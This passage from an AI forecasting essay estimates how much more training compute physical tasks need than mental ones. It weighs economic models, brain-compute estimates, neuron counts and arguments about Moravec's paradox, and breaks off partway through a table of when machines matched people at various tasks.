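Developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips, which can't continue for long. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute, increase their own compute a third faster than the total, and reach about 80% within five years. After that, their growth depends on the supply of new chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOMs. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow by about 0.9 OOMs a year, and a k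 of three would add a delay of a little over three years.

### Why raising GATE's single figure does not work

Adding k to *GATE*'s requirement for full automation raises the requirement for office tasks as well as physical ones. With the gap fraction at its default of 0.55, adding three OOMs raises the requirement for the start of new automation by 1.35 OOMs. At growth of 0.5 OOMs a year, the first new office task is automated 2.7 years later.

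The next table compares this shortcut with the second option, assuming that a quarter of tasks are sensorimotor. Both put full automation at 10^39.5.

| Effective compute (2025 algorithms) | Default | Requirement raised for all tasks | Only physical tasks raised by three OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^32 | 32% | 11% | 26% |
| 10^34 | 62% | 35% | 51% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% | 64% | 89% |
| 10^38 | 100% | 82% | 94% |
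| 10^39.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If only the physical requirements go up, AI at 10^36.5 can do every mental task and about half of the physical ones. With the shortcut, it can do less than two thirds of all tasks. The difference also affects growth, because investment in AI in *GATE* rises as automation makes the economy richer. A user who accidentally makes office work harder to automate also slows the investment that leads to later automation.

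Raising the gap fraction from 0.55 to about 0.65, which is within *GATE*'s permitted range, would keep the start at 10^30.6. But it would still raise the requirement for every task after the first, by about 1.3 orders of magnitude for the task in the middle of the ranking.

### Davidson's dates for different requirements

Davidson's 2023 report uses a full simulation to show how changing the training requirement changes the first year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. The requirements are for training with 2020 algorithms. The third column is calculated from the first two.

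| Requirement for all cognitive tasks | Effective FLOP gap | AI can do 20% of tasks at | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 OOMs | 10^30 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 OOMs | 10^32 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 OOMs | 10^33 | 2050 |

These dates are now outdated. Davidson took 3×10^24 FLOP as the largest training run so far, which is less than a hundredth of the size of Grok 4's. He also assumed that algorithms double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, or 0.12 OOMs a year, and said that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. The spacing between the dates is still useful. Raising the requirement by six OOMs delays the date by 12 years, or two years per OOM, the same as in the simple rule at 0.5 OOMs a year.

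This spacing does not measure the effect of a physical requirement, because the compute needed for the first 20% of tasks also rises, by three OOMs between the first row and the last. AI therefore starts to speed up research later, which delays every subsequent stage. Davidson notes that the dates are very sensitive to the gap. If the requirement for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap brings full automation forward, because AI can start helping with research sooner.

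A physical requirement should therefore raise the top of the range of training requirements and leave the bottom unchanged. In Davidson's model, a user can try to do this by raising the full requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 and widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven, which keeps the 20% mark at 10^32. Oddly, AI then automates its first 6% of tasks about two and a half years earlier than before, which triggers an early surge of investment.

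This happens because the code uses the gap between the 20% and 100% thresholds to space the thresholds below 20% as well, so widening the gap spreads those out too. The compute needed for 5% of tasks falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. Raising the requirement for physical tasks such as plumbing therefore also cuts the compute needed for simple clerical work by a factor of about twelve.

Holding the lower thresholds fixed removes this effect. The climb from 20% to 100% then takes about 11 years, compared with 8.6 in the original code and about five in Davidson's best guess, where the gap is four OOMs. The three extra OOMs would add about six years, which is no better than the simple rule. But this change also raises the compute needed for half of all tasks by the full three OOMs, from 10^33.7 to 10^36.7. Unless half the economy is sensorimotor, that raises the requirement for much mental work too,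 so six years is probably too long for an increase limited to physical tasks.

### When automated research comes first

If physical tasks are harder than all mental tasks, AI will already have taken over the mental part of research by the time it needs the last k OOMs. Effective compute may be growing much faster by then, so each of those OOMs should take less time.

Davidson's simulations suggest that the difference could be large. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time is 2.4 years for algorithmic efficiency and 2.7 years for computing power per dollar. One year before, the doubling times are 0.2 and 0.3 years. Leaving aside growth in spending, the two together gain an OOM in about four years at the earlier pace and about five months at the later one. Davidson also argues that once AI can do all cognitive tasks, the next doubling of algorithmic efficiency might take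 a month or less. If efficiency kept doubling monthly, a k of three would add ten months and a k of seven about two years.

I would not rely on those last figures, because they extend the fastest part of the simulation.

 Several things could stop that pace from lasting, or keep robots from benefiting from it.

If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, as the evidence on transformers suggests, automated researchers will need more chips as well as new ideas, which Ho says could slow any rapid acceleration. Phil Trammell adds in a July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that millions of virtual researchers may be hard to use well, because someone has to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

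More chips, in turn, require physical work. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories in which construction took between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. As long as people pour the concrete and install the machines, AI can improve the plans but can't shorten construction as much as it shortens a software project. Some of the physical tasks that can't be automated without more compute therefore also limit how fast the supply of compute can grow.

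The acceleration may also not carry over to robots. If robot training advances on its own timeline, a tenfold improvement in language-model training might improve it by much less. If the missing input is data from real machines, even a thousand automated researchers would have to wait for robots to collect it, unless they could build a good enough simulation. In either case, an extra physical requirement could delay the automation of physical tasks by at least as many years as the simple rule implies.

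### Bara's 92 years

A much longer delay comes from a line of work in economics that deals with the cost of running AI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes an economy in which people and computers can do the same work. The amount of a task that gets done is

X = L + Q / α,

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to the task, and α is the compute that replaces one unit of human work. If computers cannot do the task at all, α is infinite.

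Restrepo assumes that AGI eventually makes α finite for every task. This includes physical work, on the premise that computers can control suitable machines. Q can then stand for a bundle of energy and compute. Some tasks are bottlenecks, meaning output cannot keep growing unless the economy does more of them or their value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and feeding people. As compute grows without limit, the economy automates all the bottlenecks. People still earn wages, but their share of income falls towards zero.

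*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a short 2025 paper by Marc Bara of Esade Business School, separates physical tasks from cognitive ones and gives them a much higher α. If α is infinite for an essential physical task, labour keeps a constant share of income. Bara also works through a finite case with these numbers:

- Replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 FLOP for the cognitive task and 10^21 for the physical one.
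- The economy has 10^22 FLOP a year, growing by about 22% a year.
- People supply 10^9 hours of work a year.

Automating all the cognitive work takes 10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 FLOP a year, which the economy reaches after 11.5 years. Automating the physical work takes 10^30 FLOP a year, which it reaches after 92 years. These dates are calculated correctly from inputs that are not realistic.

Growth of 22% a year adds 0.087 orders of magnitude annually, so an increase of seven orders of magnitude takes 81 years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that the world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, or 0.41 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the same increase takes 17 years.

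The starting stock of compute is also far too small. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI compute at about 10^22 FLOP a second, but the example uses 10^22 FLOP a year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the stock should be about 3×10^29 FLOP a year. The example also uses too few hours of work, which partly offsets this error. A billion hours a year is the work of half a million people, whereas *GATE* puts the world's labour force at 3.6 billion, who supply 7.2×10^12 hours at 2,000 hours each.

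The next table adds these corrections one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The last row uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to run models about threefold a year.

| Version | Enough compute to run all cognitive work | Enough compute to run all physical work |
|---|---|---|
| As published | year 11.5 | year 92 |
| Starting stock converted to FLOP a year | already | year 6 |
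| World labour force | already | year 50 |
| Compute grows 2.6-fold a year | already | year 10.5 |
| Running costs also fall threefold a year | already | year 5 |

The last two rows are optimistic. Growth of 2.6-fold a year for a decade would multiply the world's AI compute by about 14,000, and Epoch AI expects spending on AI infrastructure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, already almost 1% of world output. The threefold fall in running costs is based on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming, so it may not apply to robots. Still, plausible inputs can move the result from 92 years to 5, so it is weak evidence for a long delay.

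The seven-OOM gap is at the upper end of the range in Bara's sources. The introduction gives 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP per second for language models and 10^15 to 10^18 for robots, so the gap could be anywhere from two to seven OOMs. A seven-OOM gap also has an awkward implication in Restrepo's model, where wages are proportional to the compute a worker saves once AI does both kinds of work. If people could not change occupation, a plumber would earn ten million times as much as an accountant.

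The larger problem is that α measures runtime compute. In the corrected table, the world already had enough compute in 2025 to run all cognitive work, but people still did most of it because no one had trained AI that could take it over. Bara's calculation can show when the world would have enough compute to run robot workers that already exist, but not when developers will be able to train them, so its seven OOMs should not be used as an estimate of k.

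### Output while physical work remains human

The economy can still grow while physical automation is delayed. Suppose that AI does all mental work and that only people can do the remaining quarter of tasks, which are physical. Davidson's formula gives a range for the resulting rise in output. If everyone moves into the physical tasks, each has four times as many workers, and output rises fourfold if AI does just enough mental work to keep pace.

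AI could do far more than that, but extra accountancy is of limited use without more building and repair. The parameter ρ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With Davidson's best guess of −0.5 and unlimited AI, output rises by at most a factor of 4^3, or 64. *GATE*'s default of −0.65 makes substitution harder, which lowers the maximum to a factor of about 34.

But many accountants will not become plumbers. If nobody changes occupation, the same formula with ρ at −0.5 gives a maximum of 4^2, or 16 times. All of these figures assume that there are enough tools, buildings and machines, and a shortage would lower them considerably.

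At either maximum, people in physical jobs earn nearly all the income from work, each making about 64 times the original average wage. Employers would then have a very strong reason to pay for robot training, which could speed up a separate robot clock just when only physical tasks are left to automate.

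## What brains suggest about the compute needed for perception and movement

We can use the human brain to estimate k. The brain can do both plumbing and accountancy with finite computing power, so a machine presumably could too, and the brain's computing power is a rough guide to how much is enough. But this is mostly a guide to runtime compute, and training can take far more.

ResNet-152, a program that labels photographs, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one image, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*). Even with plenty of compute, the software may not exist. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations, and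 a lack of computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle.

### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs already did something similar. He measured computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and reasoned as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one signals edges or motion in its own patch of the image, which makes a million detections per image.
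2. The retina processes about ten images a second, or ten million detections.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would. That is about 1/30 of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would explain why the two were about evenly matched.

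This is a weak test, because nobody has measured that efficiency. If the estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, the implied efficiency would have been 1/300, which would have seemed about as plausible for a game so unlike anything brains evolved to do. The speed Deep Blue needed also depended on how it searched through moves, and a better program could have played equally well with less computing power.

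Step 4 also limits what we can infer about k, because Moravec scaled up by volume, which assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does the same amount of computing whether it guides a hand or plans a budget. The result therefore can't show that movement needs more compute than reasoning. Carlsmith reports that Moravec later suggested the retina might do more computing for its size than average brain tissue, because sight matters so much for survival. If so, 10^14 is too high for the whole brain, and vision accounts for a larger share of the total than its volume suggests.

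Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation", and Carlsmith's review shows why. The brain has about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Even the ratio of volumes could be as low as 4,000, because another published measurement of the retina's volume is much larger than Moravec's. Depending on the ratio used, scaling up his estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina gives anywhere from 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain.

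The retina also does more than Moravec included. It anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Carlsmith looked at two neural networks trained to predict the signals of retinal cells. Scaled up to a whole retina, they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate for the retina. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain would then put the brain at 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP a second. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence because the networks may be much larger than the task requires.

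### Modern estimates

Carlsmith puts more weight on a method that counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. He thinks that 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at every task, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%.

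Estimates based on counting parts can be too low or too high. Researchers needed a seven-layer network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and doing the same for every neuron in the brain would take about 2×10^21 FLOP a second. But an engineer who didn't understand Nvidia's V100 chip and counted one FLOP per transistor per clock tick would estimate 2×10^19 FLOP a second, when the chip actually performs about 10^14.

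Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP a second, based on 100 trillion synapses that each fire 1 to 100 times a second. Carlsmith, whose report Erdil recommends for the details, doubts that the average rate is anywhere near 100. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so Erdil's range implies 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over that time, which he treats as the brain's training compute.

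If the brain's total were the training requirement for human work, machines would already be able to do all of it, because Grok 4's training run used 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. Davidson's requirement of 10^36 is 11 to 13 orders of magnitude above the brain's total. The brain's total is how much computation learning takes with the brain's own design and learning methods, which developers don't have.

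The same arithmetic can at least compare physical and mental skills. The one-year-old in Moravec's paradox has lived for about 3×10^7 seconds. At the adult rate of brain compute, that is 3×10^21 to 3×10^23 FLOP, about 1.5 OOMs less than a thirty-year-old's total. By this measure, learning to see and crawl takes less training compute than learning adult mental work, which would make k negative for those skills. A thirty-year-old plumber has used about as much brain compute as an accountant of the same age, so k would be about zero for skilled trades.

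### How much of the brain handles sensing and movement

Physical work might still need more compute if most of the brain were devoted to it. Neuron counts give a rough idea of whether it is. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) cites an average of 86 billion neurons for the human brain. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, has 16.3 billion of them. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, has about 69 billion, and the remaining 0.7 billion are elsewhere in the brain.

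These counts are less certain than they look. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the total comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with average counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion for the cortex.

*The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues, 2013) reports neuron counts for one hemisphere from a 65-year-old woman, cut into 101 slices. The occipital zone at the back, which mainly handles vision, had 33.3% of the neurons. A "dorsal" region that includes the areas controlling movement, along with much else, had 27.1%. The prefrontal cortex, which scientists often associate with planning and reasoning, had only 7.6%. Even the ratio of occipital to prefrontal neurons is only 4.4, well under one order of magnitude.

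The cerebellum makes a larger difference because it has 80% of the brain's neurons, and not all of them deal with movement. According to *Advancing Cerebro-cerebellar Network Imaging with Ultra-high Field (7T) MRI*, the brain's motor networks correspond to about a third of the cerebellum's surface. *Cerebellar Contributions to Major Depression* describes a mapping study of 1,000 healthy people that linked about half of the cerebellum to higher mental and emotional functions.

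Injuries and birth defects support the same conclusion. *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) argues that researchers have long underrated the cerebellum's role in thought and language. Damage to the cerebellum makes people's movements clumsy and badly timed without paralysing them, and it can affect their speech and sentence processing in a similar way. In every well-studied case of a person born without a cerebellum, doctors found both physical problems, such as late walking, and mental ones, such as delayed language.

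The next table divides the 86 billion neurons in four ways. The final column gives the ratio in OOMs, and a negative number means sensing and movement have fewer neurons than everything else.

| Counted as sensorimotor | Sensorimotor neurons | All other neurons | Ratio | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital zone, a third of the cerebellum | 28 billion | 58 billion | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Occipital and dorsal zones, half of the cerebellum | 44 billion | 42 billion | 1.1 | 0.0 |
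| Occipital zone, all of the cerebellum | 74 billion | 12 billion | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Occipital and dorsal zones, all of the cerebellum | 79 billion | 7 billion | 11 | 1.0 |

The estimate reaches a full order of magnitude only if we count the whole cerebellum and the whole dorsal region as sensorimotor, which is clearly too much. The more realistic divisions give estimates near zero orders of magnitude.

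Counting neurons also overstates the importance of the cerebellum. Carlsmith notes that it accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use, and that most of its neurons are tiny cells with few synapses. Since his main estimate counts signals through synapses, mass may be a better guide to compute than the number of neurons. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass, and Ribeiro and colleagues found 56% of its grey matter in the occipital and dorsal zones. If the rest of the cortex's mass is distributed the same way, those zones and the entire cerebellum together make up 56% of the brain's mass. The ratio of their mass to that of the rest of the brain is then 1.3, or 0.1 OOMs.

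No brain region does only one job, so any such division is approximate. Carlsmith describes recordings from 307 neurons in the first visual area of monkeys' brains. The image explained more than 15% of the variation in activity in only about half of these neurons. In mice, neurons in the same area also respond to the animal's own movements.

A difference in network size could also produce a larger difference in training compute. If a network ten times as large needs ten times as much data, its training run takes 100 times as much compute. The most extreme division in the table would then suggest a k of two and an even division would still suggest zero, so neither supports a k of three or more.

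Bara's seven-order-of-magnitude gap in runtime compute is harder to reconcile with the evidence from brains. If the human brain divided its neurons in that proportion, only about 9,000 would be available for all thought.

### Animals with small brains

Some animals seem to perceive and move well with little computing power. A housefly has about 100,000 neurons, which Moravec treats as equivalent to 100 MIPS, a millionth of his figure for a human. He puts a mouse at 100,000 MIPS, a thousandth of the human figure. Yet flies avoid obstacles in the air and mice run over rough ground in the dark. Carlsmith describes a circuit that helps locusts jump out of the way of approaching objects, in which a single neuron appears to perform the necessary multiplication and logarithms. If animals can see and move with three to six OOMs less computing power than a person has, most of the human brain's computing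 power would seem to go to mental work, and k would be negative.

An obvious objection is that mice can't do skilled manual work, such as replacing a corroded pipe. Human hands use thousands of tools and handle objects that are slippery, fragile or out of sight, and a mouse's brain might be far too small to control such hands. Running across a floor and threading a pipe may require very different amounts of compute, even though both are movement.

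Elephants, with their versatile trunks, give some idea of how many neurons skilled handling might require. An African elephant has 257 billion neurons, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. Other mammals have on average 4.2 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. At that ratio, the elephant's 5.6 billion cortical neurons would go with about 23 billion in the cerebellum, but it has 251 billion, nearly eleven times as many. The researchers suggest that the elephant may use the extra neurons to control its trunk or to communicate through very low sounds. If the trunk accounted for all of them, controlling it would require about one extra order of magnitude of cerebellar neurons, a large increase but much smaller than the difference in neuron count between a mouse and a person.

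Moravec concluded from thirty years of robot vision research that 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in clutter. The runtime compute for these perception tasks varies by four orders of magnitude, far more than the difference between sensing and thinking in the neuron counts.

Small brains are also a poor guide to when robots will arrive. In 2000, Moravec expected robots with 5,000 MIPS, about the power of a lizard's brain, to be able to do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010. Ordinary computers passed that speed well before 2010, but the robots did not appear because there was no software that could use that power to do the chores.

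A fly needs little of the training that such software requires. According to Moravec, insects seem to have their neurons wired from birth, so a fly's brain can need little compute to run even if finding the right wiring took an enormous amount of evolution.

### The genome bottleneck

Evolution could not have wired a human brain in the same way, because human DNA holds too little information per neuron. An insect has a few hundred million bits of DNA for about 100,000 neurons, or thousands of bits per neuron. A human has about six billion bits for 86 billion neurons, or less than a tenth of a bit per neuron.

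The shortage is worse for synapses, whose strengths are roughly equivalent to an artificial network's parameters. At one byte each, the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold about 100 terabytes. The human genome has three billion base pairs, which at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. Erdil uses an even smaller figure of 400 megabytes. Much of this DNA has nothing to do with the brain, since people share a significant part of it with plants.

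Erdil concludes that DNA can specify the brain's general design, its learning rules and some basic instincts, but not what it learns, so a plumber's skill has to come from practice. On this view, evolution is more like a team of engineers who design a network and decide how to train it than like the training run itself. Forecasters therefore shouldn't treat hundreds of millions of years of animals seeing and moving as a training run for movement, or add its compute to the requirement for robots.

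The bottleneck argument rules out a detailed store of learned skills in the genome, but people could still be born with a head start in movement. DNA doesn't have to list connections one at a time, because a short rule can wire billions of neurons in a repeating pattern. The cerebellum looks like an example, since its cortex has the same microscopic structure throughout. The genome's hundreds of megabytes leave plenty of room for rules that make balance or grasping easier to learn.

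How that head start affects k depends on whether it is specific to movement. Fiez and Stoodley describe the cerebellum as a "learning machine" that predicts the results of movements and corrects them, and they suggest that it does much the same for language and thought. They also note that large language models train on more words than a person encounters in a lifetime, so the brain's advantage in learning isn't limited to physical skills. If one general method explains most of that advantage, developers who found an equally good method could use it for both robots and office software, and k could stay near zero. If evolution instead gave the brain better algorithms for old skills such as grasping than for new ones such as accountancy, k could be several OOMs even though both kinds of work use similar numbers of neurons.

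## The evolutionary argument and the record of which tasks machines learned first

Physical and mental work use similar numbers of neurons, but evolution may have made the brain better at learning to grasp objects than at learning accounting. Moravec and Erdil argue that it did, and that machines will therefore master manual skills late. Seventy years of AI research provide a record for checking that prediction.

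### Moravec's two explanations

The earliest explanation was that computers were too slow. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, noted that the hardest tasks to automate were the ones people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. He thought the machines of the time were 100,000 to a million times too slow for these tasks. He compared the problem to aircraft design, where weak engines force designers to get every detail of the wing right, but "with enough power anything will fly". He believed the electronics industry could close the gap in ten years.

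Ten years later, in *Mind Children*, Moravec added the evolutionary explanation. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and argued that it works only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it. People overlook the older skills because everyone has them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about chess. Magnus Carlsen is far better than almost anyone else, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, so people in general are bad at chess.

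Moravec's forecasts from this theory went wrong. In 1991 he expected robots of 2000 to 2010 to clean bathrooms, tune car engines and cook gourmet meals. He expected later generations to learn from their mistakes, then to rehearse tasks in simulation, and to reason like people only in the 2030s. But *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) still put cooking a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad at the "early research stage", although chatbots could already explain the recipes.

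### Erdil's argument

Erdil thinks that age alone can't explain the paradox. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. His version has five steps:

1. Natural selection refines a skill heavily only if the skill is old and doing it better helps an animal survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication meets only the first, since there is little advantage in being articulate when nobody else is. Research and management are too new.
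2. The brain therefore has highly refined algorithms for perception and movement, along with specialised organs such as eyes.
3. Performance depends on compute, data and algorithms. The largest AI systems already match or exceed the brain in compute and far exceed it in data, so where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms.
4. A machine with worse algorithms can catch up by using more compute or more data.
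5. As compute grows, machines will first master the tasks that evolution refined least and for which training data is plentiful.

The first step assumes there was room for improvement. If evolution found the best way to grasp a branch early on, the next hundred million years added nothing. Erdil accepts this and takes AI's poor performance at some tasks as a sign that better designs exist. That is partly circular, because the argument is supposed to explain this poor performance.

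The third step holds for language models but not for robots. Epoch AI estimates that π0.5, a leading model for household robots from the company Physical Intelligence, took 6×10^22 FLOP to train, including its earlier training on text and images. That is below 10^23, the low end of Erdil's range for a human brain. Robots also have far less experience of handling objects than a child does. They could be clumsy because they have had less compute and less experience, even if their algorithms were as good as the brain's.

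Erdil's argument can be written in terms of k. The training requirement for either kind of work is the brain's lifetime compute multiplied by how much less efficiently machines learn than brains do. If a is that disadvantage in OOMs, the brain's compute cancels out, and

k = a(sensorimotor tasks) − a(hardest cognitive tasks).

If machines were a million times less efficient than brains at learning plumbing and a thousand times less at learning science, k would be three. Erdil estimates neither number, so his argument supports a positive k but doesn't show how large it is. Davidson's requirement of 10^36 already implies a disadvantage of 11 to 13 OOMs for the hardest mental work, which is surprisingly large for skills that evolution supposedly neglected.

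### The gap between ordinary and excellent performers

Nobody can directly measure how strongly evolution selected for a skill, so Erdil suggests using variation between people as a proxy, since strong selection leaves little variation. No one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as average, but some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others. A small gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, should therefore indicate a skill that evolution has refined heavily and that machines will master late. By this measure, chess is easier for machines than language, and language is easier than muscle control.

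Readers disputed this when a copy of Erdil's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that walking seems easy only because adults have forgotten the years they spent learning it, and that gymnasts and basketball players move far better than ordinary people. Another replied that walking and running are ancient skills, but gymnastics and basketball are not. The best marathon runners take about two hours, and a random 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, a ratio of 4.5. Giving a random person 4.5 times as long to think would not help them beat a chess champion.

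That comparison measures chess ability by wins and running ability by speed. A runner who is only 10% faster than a rival also wins nearly every race, so the gap in running is enormous too when measured by wins.

A small gap between people can also mean that a task is too simple for anyone to excel at. Most adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, though evolution did not prepare them for it. Literate adults also rarely misread a printed letter, although reading is only a few thousand years old, and according to Moravec, good programs for reading print did not appear until the end of the 1980s. Recognising objects in photographs is a more serious problem for the proxy. The skill is ancient and nearly everyone is good at it, yet machines matched people at a standard version of it before they beat the best players at Go, where the gap between people is huge.

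### How the predictions have fared

Erdil predicted that AI would take over the abstract parts of research, software engineering, digital art and much of senior management before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, but he gave no dates.

Two years later, the order looks right. AI writes software and does original mathematics. In digital art, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that American adults correctly identify images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, down from 71% for early versions of the image generator Midjourney. Management is harder to judge. Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive while people kept the jobs for social and legal reasons, so the lack of AI chief executives isn't evidence against his prediction.

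Automation is well behind in the manual trades. Rivière and Denain looked for robots that could connect the cables inside a desktop computer, a fair stand-in for a mechanic's work in a cramped space, and found none that had attempted the whole job. The closest thing to assembling IKEA furniture was a robot that held planks in place while a person drove the screws.

Erdil's list is only a weak test of the theory. Chatbots were already writing code in December 2024, and anyone who thought that machines learn whatever has the most data would have made nearly the same list. Research and management are a better test, because Erdil placed them early despite a shortage of data. Progress in mathematics supports that placement, although computers can check proofs but not business strategies.

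Running doesn't fit the theory well, because it is an old skill and animals that ran badly were more likely to be eaten. At Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in 2025, only six teams finished, all in more than two and a half hours. A year later the winning robot completed the course autonomously in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). In August 2026 another humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). These records depend on motors and batteries as well as control, and cars have been faster than people for over a century. But staying upright at that speed takes skilled control, and robots could do it before they could cook pasta.

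### Narayanan's critique

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In his January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks and ratings of how hard each task is for people and for machines. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, had already called the idea a myth that had grown up in the field in 1983, according to the encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox*.

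Narayanan's main objection is that the apparent paradox comes from which tasks researchers choose to discuss. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, and nobody writes papers about them. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Suppose there were 100 tasks of each of the four kinds. Human difficulty would be unrelated to machine difficulty across all 400, but among the 200 that researchers discuss, every task that is easy for people would be hard for machines, and vice versa.

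The best reply is that automation models cover only the tasks people are paid to do. Few people are paid for tasks that no one can do, and machines have already taken over most paid work that was easy for both people and machines, such as adding long columns of figures. The easy jobs that still employ people are therefore the ones that have been hard for machines, so the pattern is probably real among today's jobs. However, this reply explains the pattern by the other tasks dropping out of paid work, which doesn't require evolution. It also concerns how hard a task is for people, whereas k compares physical tasks with mental ones. Heart surgery is physical and hard for people, so the popular version of the paradox gives no clear prediction about it.

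Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning were programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks under fixed rules. Such programs failed in real situations, which require common sense, and common sense is hard for machines. He suggests there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the foundation that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

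Language models are evidence against the last point. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) notes that they can solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't write down the answer with a pencil. At least one kind of abstract reasoning can therefore develop without a body. Narayanan would answer that mathematics, like chess, gives quick and reliable feedback. A machine can't write a million legal arguments and learn immediately which ones were good, and its medical reasoning can't go beyond existing medical knowledge. If he is right, the hardest mental work has a higher training requirement than success in mathematics suggests. Physical tasks would be no easier, but k would be smaller and possibly negative.

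Narayanan's example of a failed prediction is computer vision. People cited it as proof of the paradox until 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became good at recognising objects. The main ideas behind those networks dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Narayanan concludes that robotics could have a similar breakthrough at any time, and that researchers who call it a hard problem are offering false comfort. A defender of the paradox can reply that labelling a photograph is much easier than seeing well enough to work in a cluttered kitchen. Even so, a forecaster in 2010 who gave object recognition a very high training requirement would have been badly wrong.

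Narayanan adds that society doesn't need such predictions, because new technology spreads slowly. Factories, for example, took 40 years to replace steam with electricity. Slow adoption is a reason not to worry much about a shift of two or three years in the date of full automation, but it doesn't help a modeller choose k.

### The record, with compute

The dates below are approximate and refer to standard tests, which cover less than the full human skill. The table uses the network ResNet-152 for image recognition. The Go figure is the low end of the record-setting runs of 2016 to 2022 in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). The figures for video games, language and household work come from Epoch AI.

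| Task | Machines matched people | Training compute (FLOP) | What the machine learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1940s | none | programmed rules |
| Chess | 1997 | very little | programmed rules, advice from grandmasters |
| Recognising objects in photographs | about 2015 | 10^19 | labelled photographs |
| Transcribing speech | about 2016 | unknown | recordings |
| Go | 2016 | roughly 10^21 or more | recorded games and play against itself |
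| StarCraft II and Dota 2 (video games) | 2019 | about 10^23 | mostly play against itself |
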